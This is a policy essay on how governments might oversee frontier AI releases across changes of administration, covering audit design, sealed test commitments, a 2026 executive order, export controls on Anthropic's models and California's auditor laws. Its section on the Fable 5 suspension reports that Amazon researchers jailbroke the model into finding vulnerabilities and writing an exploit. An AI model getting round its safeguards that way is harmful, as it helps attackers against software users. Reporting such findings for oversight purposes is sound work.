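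The Federal Reserve has gradually disclosed more about its stress-test models. In 2016 Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, argued that full disclosure would let banks "game the system" by taking risks that the models measured poorly (Leitner and Williams 2020, a summary also titled *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*). In 2019 the Fed began to reveal more about some equations and key variables, and to show what its models predicted for hypothetical loan portfolios. Leitner and Williams warned that banks might crowd into those portfolios because the Fed's treatment of them would be more predictable.

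In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would seek comments on making its stress tests more transparent, and banking groups sued it the next day. In October 2025 it proposed to publish its full models and each year's recession scenarios, and to invite comments before making important changes to the models. In February 2026 it finalized that year's scenarios but kept banks' existing stress-test capital requirements until 2027 so that it could first consider the comments on its models.

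The Fed announced the change of direction before President Trump returned to office, so political turnover can't fully explain it. But the episode shows that secrecy is hard to restore. Even if a later Fed board stopped publishing updates, banks would still have the old models and could guess much of what had changed. Inviting comments before every important change could also slow the Fed down, as a similar duty slowed the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

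### What a later government can learn

Governments, like developers, might study a test in order to beat it. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) considers what happens when a new government inherits stable, well-documented criteria for approving official decisions. The paper is about AI in public administration, where officials need such criteria to show courts and legislators that automated decisions are lawful. The criteria make blatant abuses easy to spot. But a government that wants to misuse its power can submit one draft after another, see which ones pass, and end up with a harmful policy that formally meets the criteria.

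In his model, each attempt has a probability ρ of producing something harmful that passes review, and a probability ψ that it then survives challenges for long enough to matter. The chance that at least one of *M* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − ρψ)<sup>*M*</sup>

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success (ρψ = 2%), the chance of at least one success is 18% over ten attempts and 87% over a hundred. More uniform criteria raise ρ because officials can use what they learn from one attempt in the next. Peterson concludes that standardisation can reduce abuse at first by exposing obvious violations, but may increase it later by making the criteria easier to exploit.

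Peterson doesn't want governments to keep fewer records. His model separates auditability, which helps outsiders spot abuse, from standardisation, which helps insiders get round the rules. It also includes three safeguards: limits on how many attempts officials can make, separation between the people who review a policy and those who carry it out, and quick ways to challenge and reverse decisions. The argument is theoretical, and he offers testable predictions but no data from a real change of government.

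Some of this argument applies to release thresholds. Officials in charge of a test might want to help a friendly company or block a hostile one. If the test never changed, they could try different settings in private until a model got the score they wanted, then use those settings in an official test that broke no rule. Peterson's worry is greatest when a system handles many decisions, whereas a government tests few leading AI models a year. But private trial runs are cheap, so *M* could still be large.

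Keeping test tasks secret from developers protects against companies but not against a later government, because the officials who run the test can read the tasks. Drawing new tasks at random for each model can protect against both if officials can't rig the draw, because it would make some of what officials had learned useless.

### Auditing one release in five

An overseer without enough staff to test every model could choose some at random. In the earlier example, a developer could make a profit of 30 from its model and avoid a block by spending 15 on safeguards. If the overseer audits one release in five and blocks any audited model without safeguards, a developer that skips them loses only 6 on average. To make safeguards worthwhile, the overseer would have to threaten a loss of more than 75, for instance by adding a fine of more than 45 to the lost profit. A penalty that large is harder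 to impose once a developer has skipped safeguards, so random selection can make time inconsistency worse.

Four out of five models would also be released without an audit. This may be acceptable for the many models that are much less capable than the leading ones, because a missed problem would probably do limited harm and a later audit might still find it. An overseer with enough resources should test every one of the few models that could cause a catastrophe, and choose only the test tasks at random.

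Random selection also makes the overseer hard to check. Even if it honestly gives each release a one-in-five chance of being audited, a company with ten releases has an 11% chance of never being audited. If five companies each release ten models, there is a 43% chance that at least one of them is never audited. So if the president's favourite company went unaudited through ten releases, outsiders would have grounds for suspicion but very little proof of favouritism.

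An unannounced cut in the audit rate would be even harder to detect. Suppose a new government halved the rate from 20% to 10%. To have an 80% chance of noticing, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest overseer, an outsider would have to watch roughly 80 releases, and the government might change again before then.

### Public draws and sealed commitments

Outsiders don't need to rely on these statistics if they can watch the draw. The overseer could publish a numbered list of models awaiting release and commit to auditing those whose number ends in either of two digits. A public lottery, named in advance, would pick the digits the next day, and anyone could then work out which models the overseer had to audit. Colorado's election officials similarly roll ten-sided dice in public to help select the ballots they recheck after an election.

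Developers must submit their final models before the draw, or they could replace a model that was picked with a cleaner one. The overseer must name the lottery and the method in advance, or it could try several combinations and use the result it liked best. The list of models must also be complete, since a model that isn't on it can't be picked. The same method works for a random cut-off, provided the draw takes place after the model is scored.

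Test tasks are more difficult because the overseer can't publish them before the test. It can instead publish a sealed commitment beforehand, which is a short code (a cryptographic hash) that anyone can calculate from the document containing the tasks. It is impractical to work out the document from the code or to find a different document that gives the same code. After the test, the overseer publishes the document, and anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that the document hasn't changed.

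For example, the laboratory could seal each of its 5,000 tasks separately and publish the codes in a numbered list. After a developer submits a model, a public draw picks 100 numbers. The laboratory runs those tasks, then publishes them with the marking rules it sealed alongside them. Outsiders can check that it used the tasks drawn and didn't swap hard ones for easy ones. Publishing 100 tasks after each test would use up the pool in 50 releases, so the laboratory would have to keep writing new tasks and publish their codes before using them.

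Before sealing a short secret, such as a whole-number cut-off between 40 and 60, the overseer has to add a long random string to it, and later reveal both. Otherwise a developer could calculate the codes for all 21 possible cut-offs and see which one matched. Sealing also doesn't show that the overseer chose the number fairly. An official who wanted to help a company could seal a cut-off of 60 from the start, and the code would still match. A public draw prevents that, so it is better for anything that doesn't have to stay secret before the test.

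Some tasks would be too dangerous to publish even afterwards, such as detailed tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon. The overseer could publish the codes for these tasks but show the tasks themselves only to a few people with security clearance, including some whom the government of the day didn't appoint. The public would then have to trust those people. The same arrangement could work for the classified US cyber benchmark.

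A new government could still cancel the draw, refuse to open a sealed task or replace the whole pool. But the missing draw, unopened code or new list would be public, so observers wouldn't need 80 releases to notice.

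## The case for judging each model separately

Public draws and sealed tasks can keep an overseer honest about how it runs a test, but somebody still has to know what to test for. People who favour discretion doubt that anyone does yet. They would rather have capable officials examine each leading model with whatever tests seem useful at the time, then make a decision that applies only to that model.

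A Semafor column made this argument after the White House declined to release its testing framework in August 2026. The columnist accepted that nobody would tolerate secret tests for medicines or cars, but thought the government had no settled method to hide. He compared today's AI models to aeroplanes in the 1920s, when safe flight was still decades of research and regulation away. On this view, a binding threshold written now would give a false impression of knowledge.

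OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company's new model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but didn't produce a complete working attack on its own, so it fell below the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI still gave it stronger safeguards and a phased release, partly because it thought no benchmark could anticipate everything people might do with the model, including by pairing it with other software. A rule based only on the threshold would not have addressed this concern.

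Supporters of discretion also worry about helping attackers. If one of the government's test tasks used an unrepaired flaw in the software that runs power stations, publishing the task would tell attackers about the flaw. The Semafor columnist thought the main use of early access was to give the government a head start in cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway.

Their other concern is speed. President Trump called off the first signing of his 2026 order on AI testing because he didn't want to slow innovation, according to CBS News. The draft he abandoned in May would have given the government 90 days with a model, and the version he signed in June cut this to 30, according to Tom's Hardware. If the length of the longest task that rivals' models can complete doubles every four months, as in the earlier example, it would grow by about 68% during a 90-day wait and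 19% during a 30-day one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has also warned that companies might use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

### What pollution inspectors in India knew

The best experimental evidence for discretion comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random instead of choosing the targets.

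The extra inspections improved compliance only slightly and found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections that the regulator targeted. Duflo and colleagues used the results to estimate an economic model of how the regulator chose its targets. They found that half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

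A simple example shows how judgement could have such a large effect. Suppose two of ten new AI models are dangerous and an overseer can examine only two. If it picks at random, it will find 0.4 dangerous models on average. If its staff know the developers and have seen earlier models, and this raises the chance that each pick is dangerous to 60%, it will find 1.2 on average.

This is consistent with the Chilean fish-market trial, in which surprise visits worked better than predictable ones. The Chilean trial varied how predictable the visits were, whereas the Gujarat trial randomised which plants received extra visits. An overseer could use judgement to choose its targets and still pick the visit dates at random.

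The Gujarat trial supports a narrower kind of discretion than the White House has used. The regulator could choose which plants to inspect, but the pollution limits were already fixed. Choosing targets also matters less when there are only a few leading AI models and the overseer can test them all. Duflo and colleagues' model assumes that the regulator wants to reduce pollution as much as possible. An official who wanted to protect a friendly company could use the same discretion to leave it alone.

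### Executive Order 14409

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), leaves most decisions about leading models to officials and developers. It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark for cyber capability and to design a voluntary scheme based on it.

Under the scheme, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early. The partners may get the model well before the public does, and the order doesn't limit how long they have it to themselves.

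Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. The order mentions only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might not be covered. It also sets no consequence for a model that does badly in the review. The classified cut-off therefore triggers a review for developers that volunteer, and is not a release threshold.

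Under one clause, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export controls. The order therefore created no new power to stop a release, but the government could still use its existing powers to do so.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways dangerous models might escape review. Major developers could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, or the review could be too short to find the problem. It also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract hackers.

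A White House official told CBS News on 3 August that the testing framework was finished, but gave no details. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework was unclassified but still not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework remained unpublished on 10 September, and no report of its release had appeared by 4 December.

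Developers seem to be using the review process. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". But neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even say who took part.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Ten days after signing the voluntary order, the administration used export controls to restrict two models that Anthropic had already released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos, which has fewer, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

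The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | |
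| 12 June | Commerce issues its order and Anthropic suspends access | 0 |
| 26 June | Government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations | 14 |
| 30 June | Government lifts the controls | 18 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public | 19 |

The dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The controls lasted 18 days, and the public was without Fable for 19.

The department's letter cited national security but gave no specific concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The administration's public explanation was that hostile users might "jailbreak" the models, or get round their safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one of them.

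Anthropic said the finding was minor. It reported that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government didn't publish its own analysis. Anonymous sources suggested that officials also feared a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the flaw, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treats this as unconfirmed.

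The suspension ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company said the classifier stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement in exchange for promises to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity.

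Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government make the decision harder to interpret. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Its chief executive had also reportedly refused requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Officials may have acted only because of the jailbreak, but without a published standard, outsiders can't check whether they would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

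Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. It has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on added capability. The lack of such a scale in June supports the view that no settled method existed, but it also means the government took a widely used product offline without one.

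### The gated release of GPT-5.6

The next intervention came before a release, when the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios's source said officials acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

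OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June with around 20 organisations, which it didn't name, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI said publicly that it had shared their names with the government. Altman went further in a memo to staff, saying the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported.

The general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. By then, OpenAI had held more meetings with officials, and CAISI had done more testing while the company's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

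The official may have been legally right about GPT-5.6. But OpenAI received the request while Anthropic's models were still offline, so it had good reason to think that refusing could have serious consequences. Fear of the same treatment may not fully explain OpenAI's response, because it had been discussing the release with the administration since before Anthropic suspended its models. OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders.

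The administration never published a test result or explained what the extra 13 days had achieved, so outsiders can't tell whether the model became safer or officials just became more comfortable with it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers chemical and biological threats as well as cybersecurity, unlike the June order. Each company promised four layers of control:

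- internal controls that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team that checks those controls and fixes problems
- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of the company's board that reviews the audits and makes the company fix any faults.

Trump presented the accord as an alternative to heavier regulation, calling the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

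The accord gives much of the government's discretion to the companies. It names no capability at which a company must delay a release, and an auditor can confirm that a company's controls work without judging whether they are strict enough. The companies could still agree on more precise terms. At a meeting on 3 December, they committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

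The accord was still in force in early December. The administration had also kept the option of acting after something goes wrong. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which he announced on 4 October, is considering how existing liability laws might apply to AI companies. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February.

### What the critics want published

Most critics of the framework accept that some parts should stay secret. De Mooy calls security reviews before release reasonable in principle. But she distinguishes a process with published criteria and deadlines from discretion, which she thinks depends on relationships and often on politics. Besides the public threshold, she wants developers to be given the reasons for a decision and to be able to appeal to another government authority. She also wants annual figures on how many models the government reviewed,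 how long the reviews took and how they ended.

Publishing these figures would not help anyone attack a power station. Security is a reason to hide the test tasks, and perhaps the exact cut-off, but not the number of reviews or the right to appeal. If nobody knows which tests matter, that is a good reason to keep changing the tests, but officials can still say who makes a decision and how long it may take without knowing how to measure danger.

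The choice of trusted partners has received less attention than the tests. De Mooy says about 100 organisations had access under unpublished criteria, which could leave out researchers and smaller companies with nobody to negotiate for them. A bank that gets a new model a month before its competitors can repair its software first, so officials are giving it a commercial advantage as well as a security tool.

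Secrecy may also favour large AI companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. Ferguson worries that formal rules will protect established companies, but a secret framework could do so too, because only the companies that officials invite can prepare for it.

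The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the agency has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. The federation proposes giving the assessments to government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The extra step would take time and money, but outsiders could then check a classified test without publishing it.

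The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. Tim Harper of the center said the public "has a right to know" how the government interprets the law. Protect Democracy made a more serious complaint. In *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, Hale (2026) reported on a lawsuit against federal agencies and allegations that the framework could be hiding corruption. No published evidence shows that officials used the reviews corruptly, but the secrecy makes the allegation hard to disprove.

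The White House didn't answer CBS News's repeated requests for comment. In November it declined to answer specific questions about CAISSI from the Associated Press for its report *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The closest thing to an official reply is the July statement that companies make their own release decisions. But Anthropic didn't choose to withdraw Fable, so in that case there was a government decision to explain or appeal.

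### When safeguards don't protect a developer

An unpredictable overseer can frighten developers without giving them much reason to build safeguards. In the earlier example, the overseer never blocked a model that had safeguards, so a developer with a profit of 30 at stake would spend 15 on them if the chance of a block without them was above one half.

Suppose the overseer instead blocks 70% of models without safeguards and 30% of models with them. A developer that builds safeguards expects a profit of 6 (70% of 30, less 15), while one that skips them expects 9 (30% of 30). The developer therefore skips them, even though the overseer blocks most models without safeguards. Safeguards raise the developer's expected profit only if they reduce the chance of a block by more than 50 percentage points.

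The Fable suspension could make developers doubt that safeguards offer this much protection. Anthropic said it had doubled its safeguards staff in the month before launch, and that CAISI's researchers agreed that both the original and the improved safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government still suspended the model three days after its release. A 19-day suspension does a developer much less harm than the permanent block in the example, and one case may not be a good guide to the next. But no published standard showed other developers what Anthropic should have done differently.

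Discretion did produce some results. Anthropic built a new classifier and promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, and OpenAI accepted a delay it didn't want. These interventions make it believable that the government will sometimes act against a powerful company, but developers can't tell from them which models it will act against, or whether the next president would do the same. A new administration could raise the classified cut-off without announcing it, and because companies don't have to say whether they took part in a review, the public might not notice that there were fewer reviews.

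## The case for independent and multiple overseers

A president who inherits a classified cut-off can raise it without telling anyone. Some people think no wording can prevent this as long as the government of the day applies the rule. They would give the release decision to a body that politicians can't easily command, or divide it among several bodies so that no single election changes them all.

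### Why politicians give up control

The political scientist Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that a government may create an agency it can't control because its opponents could later take power. An agency that obeys the current government would also obey the next one. Those in power therefore insulate it, for example by writing its duties into detailed legislation or staffing it with professionals who are hard to dismiss, even though this limits their own control too. In the United States, the agency's opponents usually have a say in the legislation as well, and Moe argued that they use that influence to add procedures that slow the agency down.

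Rui de Figueiredo's *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (2002) found that parties with poor electoral prospects are the most likely to insulate their policies. Suppose a policy is worth 10 to a party in each term that it is fully in force. A flexible agency delivers all 10, but only while the party governs. An insulated agency's extra procedures reduce this to 6, but the party receives it in every term. A party that expects to govern a fifth of the time would average 2 per term from the flexible agency, so it prefers the insulated one. A party that expects to govern four-fifths of the time would average 8 from the flexible agency, so it prefers to keep control.

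### What made regulators' promises last

*The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) compares telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. Telephone companies face time inconsistency too, because once a company has laid its cables, the government can win votes by holding down prices, and the company can't take the cables elsewhere. Levy and Spiller found that private investment depended on limits on the regulator's discretion and on changing the rules, and on institutions such as courts that could enforce both limits.

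The best legal form varied by country. Chile put a detailed method for setting prices into a statute, which reassured investors because Chilean laws were hard to change. In Britain and Jamaica, a government with a parliamentary majority could quickly rewrite a statute, so both countries put important promises into the company's licence. Independence alone was not enough, since Jamaica had earlier tried a commission with wide discretion over prices, and investment suffered.

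American statutes are fairly hard to change because the House, the Senate and the president normally have to agree. Enforcement is a bigger problem. A telephone company wanted the government to keep its promise and could sue if it didn't, but an AI developer may be glad when nobody enforces a release threshold. For a court to help, Congress would have to let someone else sue, such as a state government or a rival that had paid for safeguards.

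### Two rules instead of one

Suppose safeguards cost a developer 60, and going without them incurs a penalty of 100 if the rule is still in force when its model is ready. Each new government has a 30% chance of repealing the rule. If the government changes once before the model is ready, the expected penalty is 70, so the developer builds the safeguards. If it changes twice, the rule has only a 49% chance of surviving (0.7 × 0.7), so the expected penalty falls to 49 and the developer skips them.

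Suppose a second jurisdiction has the same rule and the same odds, and the developer pays the penalty only once. If the two jurisdictions' politics are independent, the chance that both rules disappear is 0.51 × 0.51, or 26%. At least one rule survives 74% of the time, so safeguards are worthwhile again.

Politics in different places is rarely independent. The same companies lobby in Washington, Sacramento and Brussels, and fear of falling behind China can weaken support for regulation in all of them. Suppose there is some chance that a single political shift decides what happens to both rules, and that their outcomes are otherwise independent.

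| Chance that one wave decides both | Chance that at least one rule survives | Does the developer build safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | Yes |
| 25% | 68% | Yes |
| 50% | 61% | Yes, but only just |
| 75% | 55% | No |
| 100% | 49% | No |

The second jurisdiction raises the expected penalty enough only if the chance of a shared wave is below 56%. Its market must also be large enough for it to impose a substantial penalty. If it could impose a penalty of only 40, the expected penalty would be 59 even with complete independence, which is slightly too low.

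More overseers would also wrongly block more safe models. If each blocks 10% of them, two independent overseers would between them block 19%. Developers might respond by releasing fewer useful models, or by leaving the smaller market.

### The candidates

The table compares five possible overseers. The first two rows describe bodies that Congress would have to create or strengthen.

| Overseer | Power over a release | Who appoints it | Who pays | Weakest point |
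|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, with a statute | Whatever Congress grants (none today) | Commerce Department, unless Congress requires Senate approval | Congress | It would still answer to the president |
| Federal multi-member commission | Could include blocking a model | President, with Senate approval | Congress, or fees from developers | The president can probably dismiss its members |
| California's private verifiers | None | The state approves them and developers choose among them | The companies they assess | No developer has to hire one |
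| UK AI Security Institute | None | British government | British government | It has no statute and relies on developers' cooperation |
| EU AI Office | Can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the EU | European Commission | EU budget | It belongs to a political body |

The case for a statutory CAISSI is mainly practical, since the centre already has staff who can test models. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) wants Congress to make testing mandatory and give the centre at least $100 million a year, nearly seven times its 2026 funding. The centre could also use classified information more easily than a private company. But Sexton warns that a future White House could use the power to block models for reasons unrelated to safety, and thinks the Fable 5 suspension already looked like a decision based on personal relationships.

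A statute would prevent some of what happened to the centre in 2026. Congress could require the centre to publish a result for every model it tests, which would make an instruction to stop publishing illegal. Congress could also put the centre's mission in law so that a Commerce Secretary couldn't rewrite it.

The UK institute and the EU AI Office answer to governments that American voters can't replace. The institute has the expertise to find a problem and tell the developer, but it can't stop a release, and British ministers could cut its budget or change its mission without new legislation.

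The AI Office is part of the European Commission and has much more legal power. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on makers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But the Act sets no test score at which the Commission must do so, which leaves it a lot of discretion. The Commission also proposed postponing the Act's high-risk duties.

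These governments could all change at around the same time. The next US president takes office in January 2029, Britain must hold a general election by that August, and the current Commission's term ends later that year. A developer planning to release a model in 2030 could therefore see all three change hands before the release.

### Private verifiers in California

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Newsom signed two laws on private AI auditors. SB 813 creates a category of approved auditors called independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets rules for everyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law. Under these laws private auditors would do much of the checking, which might make the checking harder for a new government to control.

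According to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must decide what expertise and independence a verifier needs, and when to suspend one. A verifier may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result. The verifier must also report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence.

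No developer has to hire a verifier, and a bad assessment doesn't stop a release. The main incentive comes from lawsuits. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI model, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A developer might pay for an audit to help defend itself later, but it has less reason to if it expects to fail the audit.

Earlier versions of the bill were stronger in some ways. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators first wanted the state's Attorney General to approve private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. Courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing could show otherwise. Certifiers would have had to withdraw certification from models that stopped meeting their requirements. Later drafts created a state commission for AI safety,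 and one of them let the commission fund itself with fees from verifiers. Legislators later dropped all of these provisions. Without the commission, the verifiers depend on an agency whose head the governor appoints.

California's AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029 and bars them from reviewing their own earlier work. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject matter at the audited company in the previous 12 months. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Illinois' SB 315 also provides for audits, which could matter if California's support for its own audits later weakened.

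California will also change governors, in January 2027. On 18 September Governor Newsom ordered the agency to finish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline. He also asked for recommendations on stationing verifiers inside leading AI companies and on a government-verified "kill switch". His successor could revoke the order and return to the statutory deadline, but could not repeal the two laws without the legislature.

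### Who chooses the auditor?

Sexton warns that verifiers could become rubber stamps because AI companies pay them. California's ban on payment by results helps only a little, since a company that dislikes this year's report can hire a different verifier next year.

Gujarat, the Indian state in the earlier inspection study, had this problem with pollution audits. Factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a trial that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to wrongly report that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

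A smokestack is easier to recheck than an AI model, because two inspectors can measure the same gas in the same way. But California could still copy the random assignment and central payment of inspectors, neither of which SB 813 requires.

Having several verifiers can weaken oversight if the developer can choose among them. Suppose each of three verifiers has an independent 20% chance of passing a dangerous model. If all three must approve the model, it gets through 0.8% of the time. If the developer can try them one after another and needs only one pass, it gets through 49% of the time. Multiple overseers therefore add protection only if the developer has to satisfy all of them, or at least disclose every failed assessment.

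### The president's power to dismiss

For most of the past century, the United States usually insulated an agency by putting several people in charge and letting the president dismiss them only for serious misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

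President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, in March 2025. He said that keeping her would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and didn't accuse her of misconduct. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be free to dismiss the people who exercise it for him. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court treated making binding regulations, deciding cases within an agency and suing in federal court as uses of executive power.

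An AI commission that could block a release would almost certainly be using executive power, so Congress probably can't protect its members from dismissal. Congress can't simply model the commission on the Federal Reserve either. On the same day, the Court left Fed governor Lisa Cook in her job by five votes to four, relying on the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would not have.

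The ruling is less clear about a body that only tests models and publishes results. The Court didn't fully define executive power, and it didn't decide whether the president can directly dismiss officials whom an agency head appoints. CAISSI's director might be one of them. Any protection this gives may matter little in practice, since the White House had already forced out one director within days.

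The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a minimum number of members to be present before a commission can act, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. Suppose a commission has five members, three from the president's party, and needs four votes for any decision. The president could dismiss the two opposition members, but the remaining three couldn't make any decisions, and the president would need the Senate's approval to fill the empty seats.

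The effect of dismissing commission members depends on how Congress wrote the threshold. If the commission needs four votes to *block* a dangerous model, dismissing two members lets every model through. If the law blocks any model above the threshold and the commission needs four votes to *lift* the block, the same dismissals leave the block in place, which gives the president a reason to keep the commission working. But a long fight over appointments could also hold back models whose developers had added good safeguards.

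Even if voting rules stop a commission from officially waiving a threshold, the president could still tell government lawyers not to take a developer to court to enforce it.

### Can Washington overrule the states?

Supporters of multiple overseers like state laws because the president can't dismiss state officials. But Congress can override state laws, which is called pre-emption. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026). An executive order can't pre-empt state laws unless Congress or a judge agrees, although some reports say this one pre-empted most state AI laws.

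Supporters of federal pre-emption of state AI rules have serious arguments. Londono's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two audit bills for a similar reason. Arnold and Amdur's *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* (2026) argues that Congress, not the states, should control a technology central to national security and foreign relations.

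Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, replies that it would be "irresponsible not to let the states try" until Congress has a real framework. He also thinks state laws help people learn what works, according to MeriTalk's *Beyer Says Lawmakers Are Behind on AI Policy, Calls for Bipartisan Action*. Some want both state and federal rules, including OpenAI, which supported the California bills while asking Congress for mandatory national requirements.

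In the survival example, replacing two independent rules with one federal rule would reduce the chance that at least one rule survives two turnovers from 74% to 49%. But a federal statute might be harder to repeal than the rules it replaced. If its chance of repeal at each turnover were only 14%, the chance of having a rule left after two turnovers would be the same as with the two independent rules. Even a 22% chance of repeal at each turnover would be low enough for the developer to build safeguards.

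Congress could also set a national minimum and let states go further, or allow state rules to return if the federal government stopped enforcing its own. The second approach would keep a single national rule in normal times without making enforcement depend entirely on the next president. It would need an objective sign that federal enforcement had stopped, such as a missed deadline for publishing test results, because an administration would be unlikely to admit that it had stopped enforcing the rules.

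### Overseers nobody elected

An oversight body strong enough to defy the president could also defy voters. In *Slaughter*, Chief Justice John Roberts argued that officials must answer to the president so that he can answer to the public, according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the decision "grievously wrong" and accused the majority of letting presidents defy the laws they are supposed to carry out.

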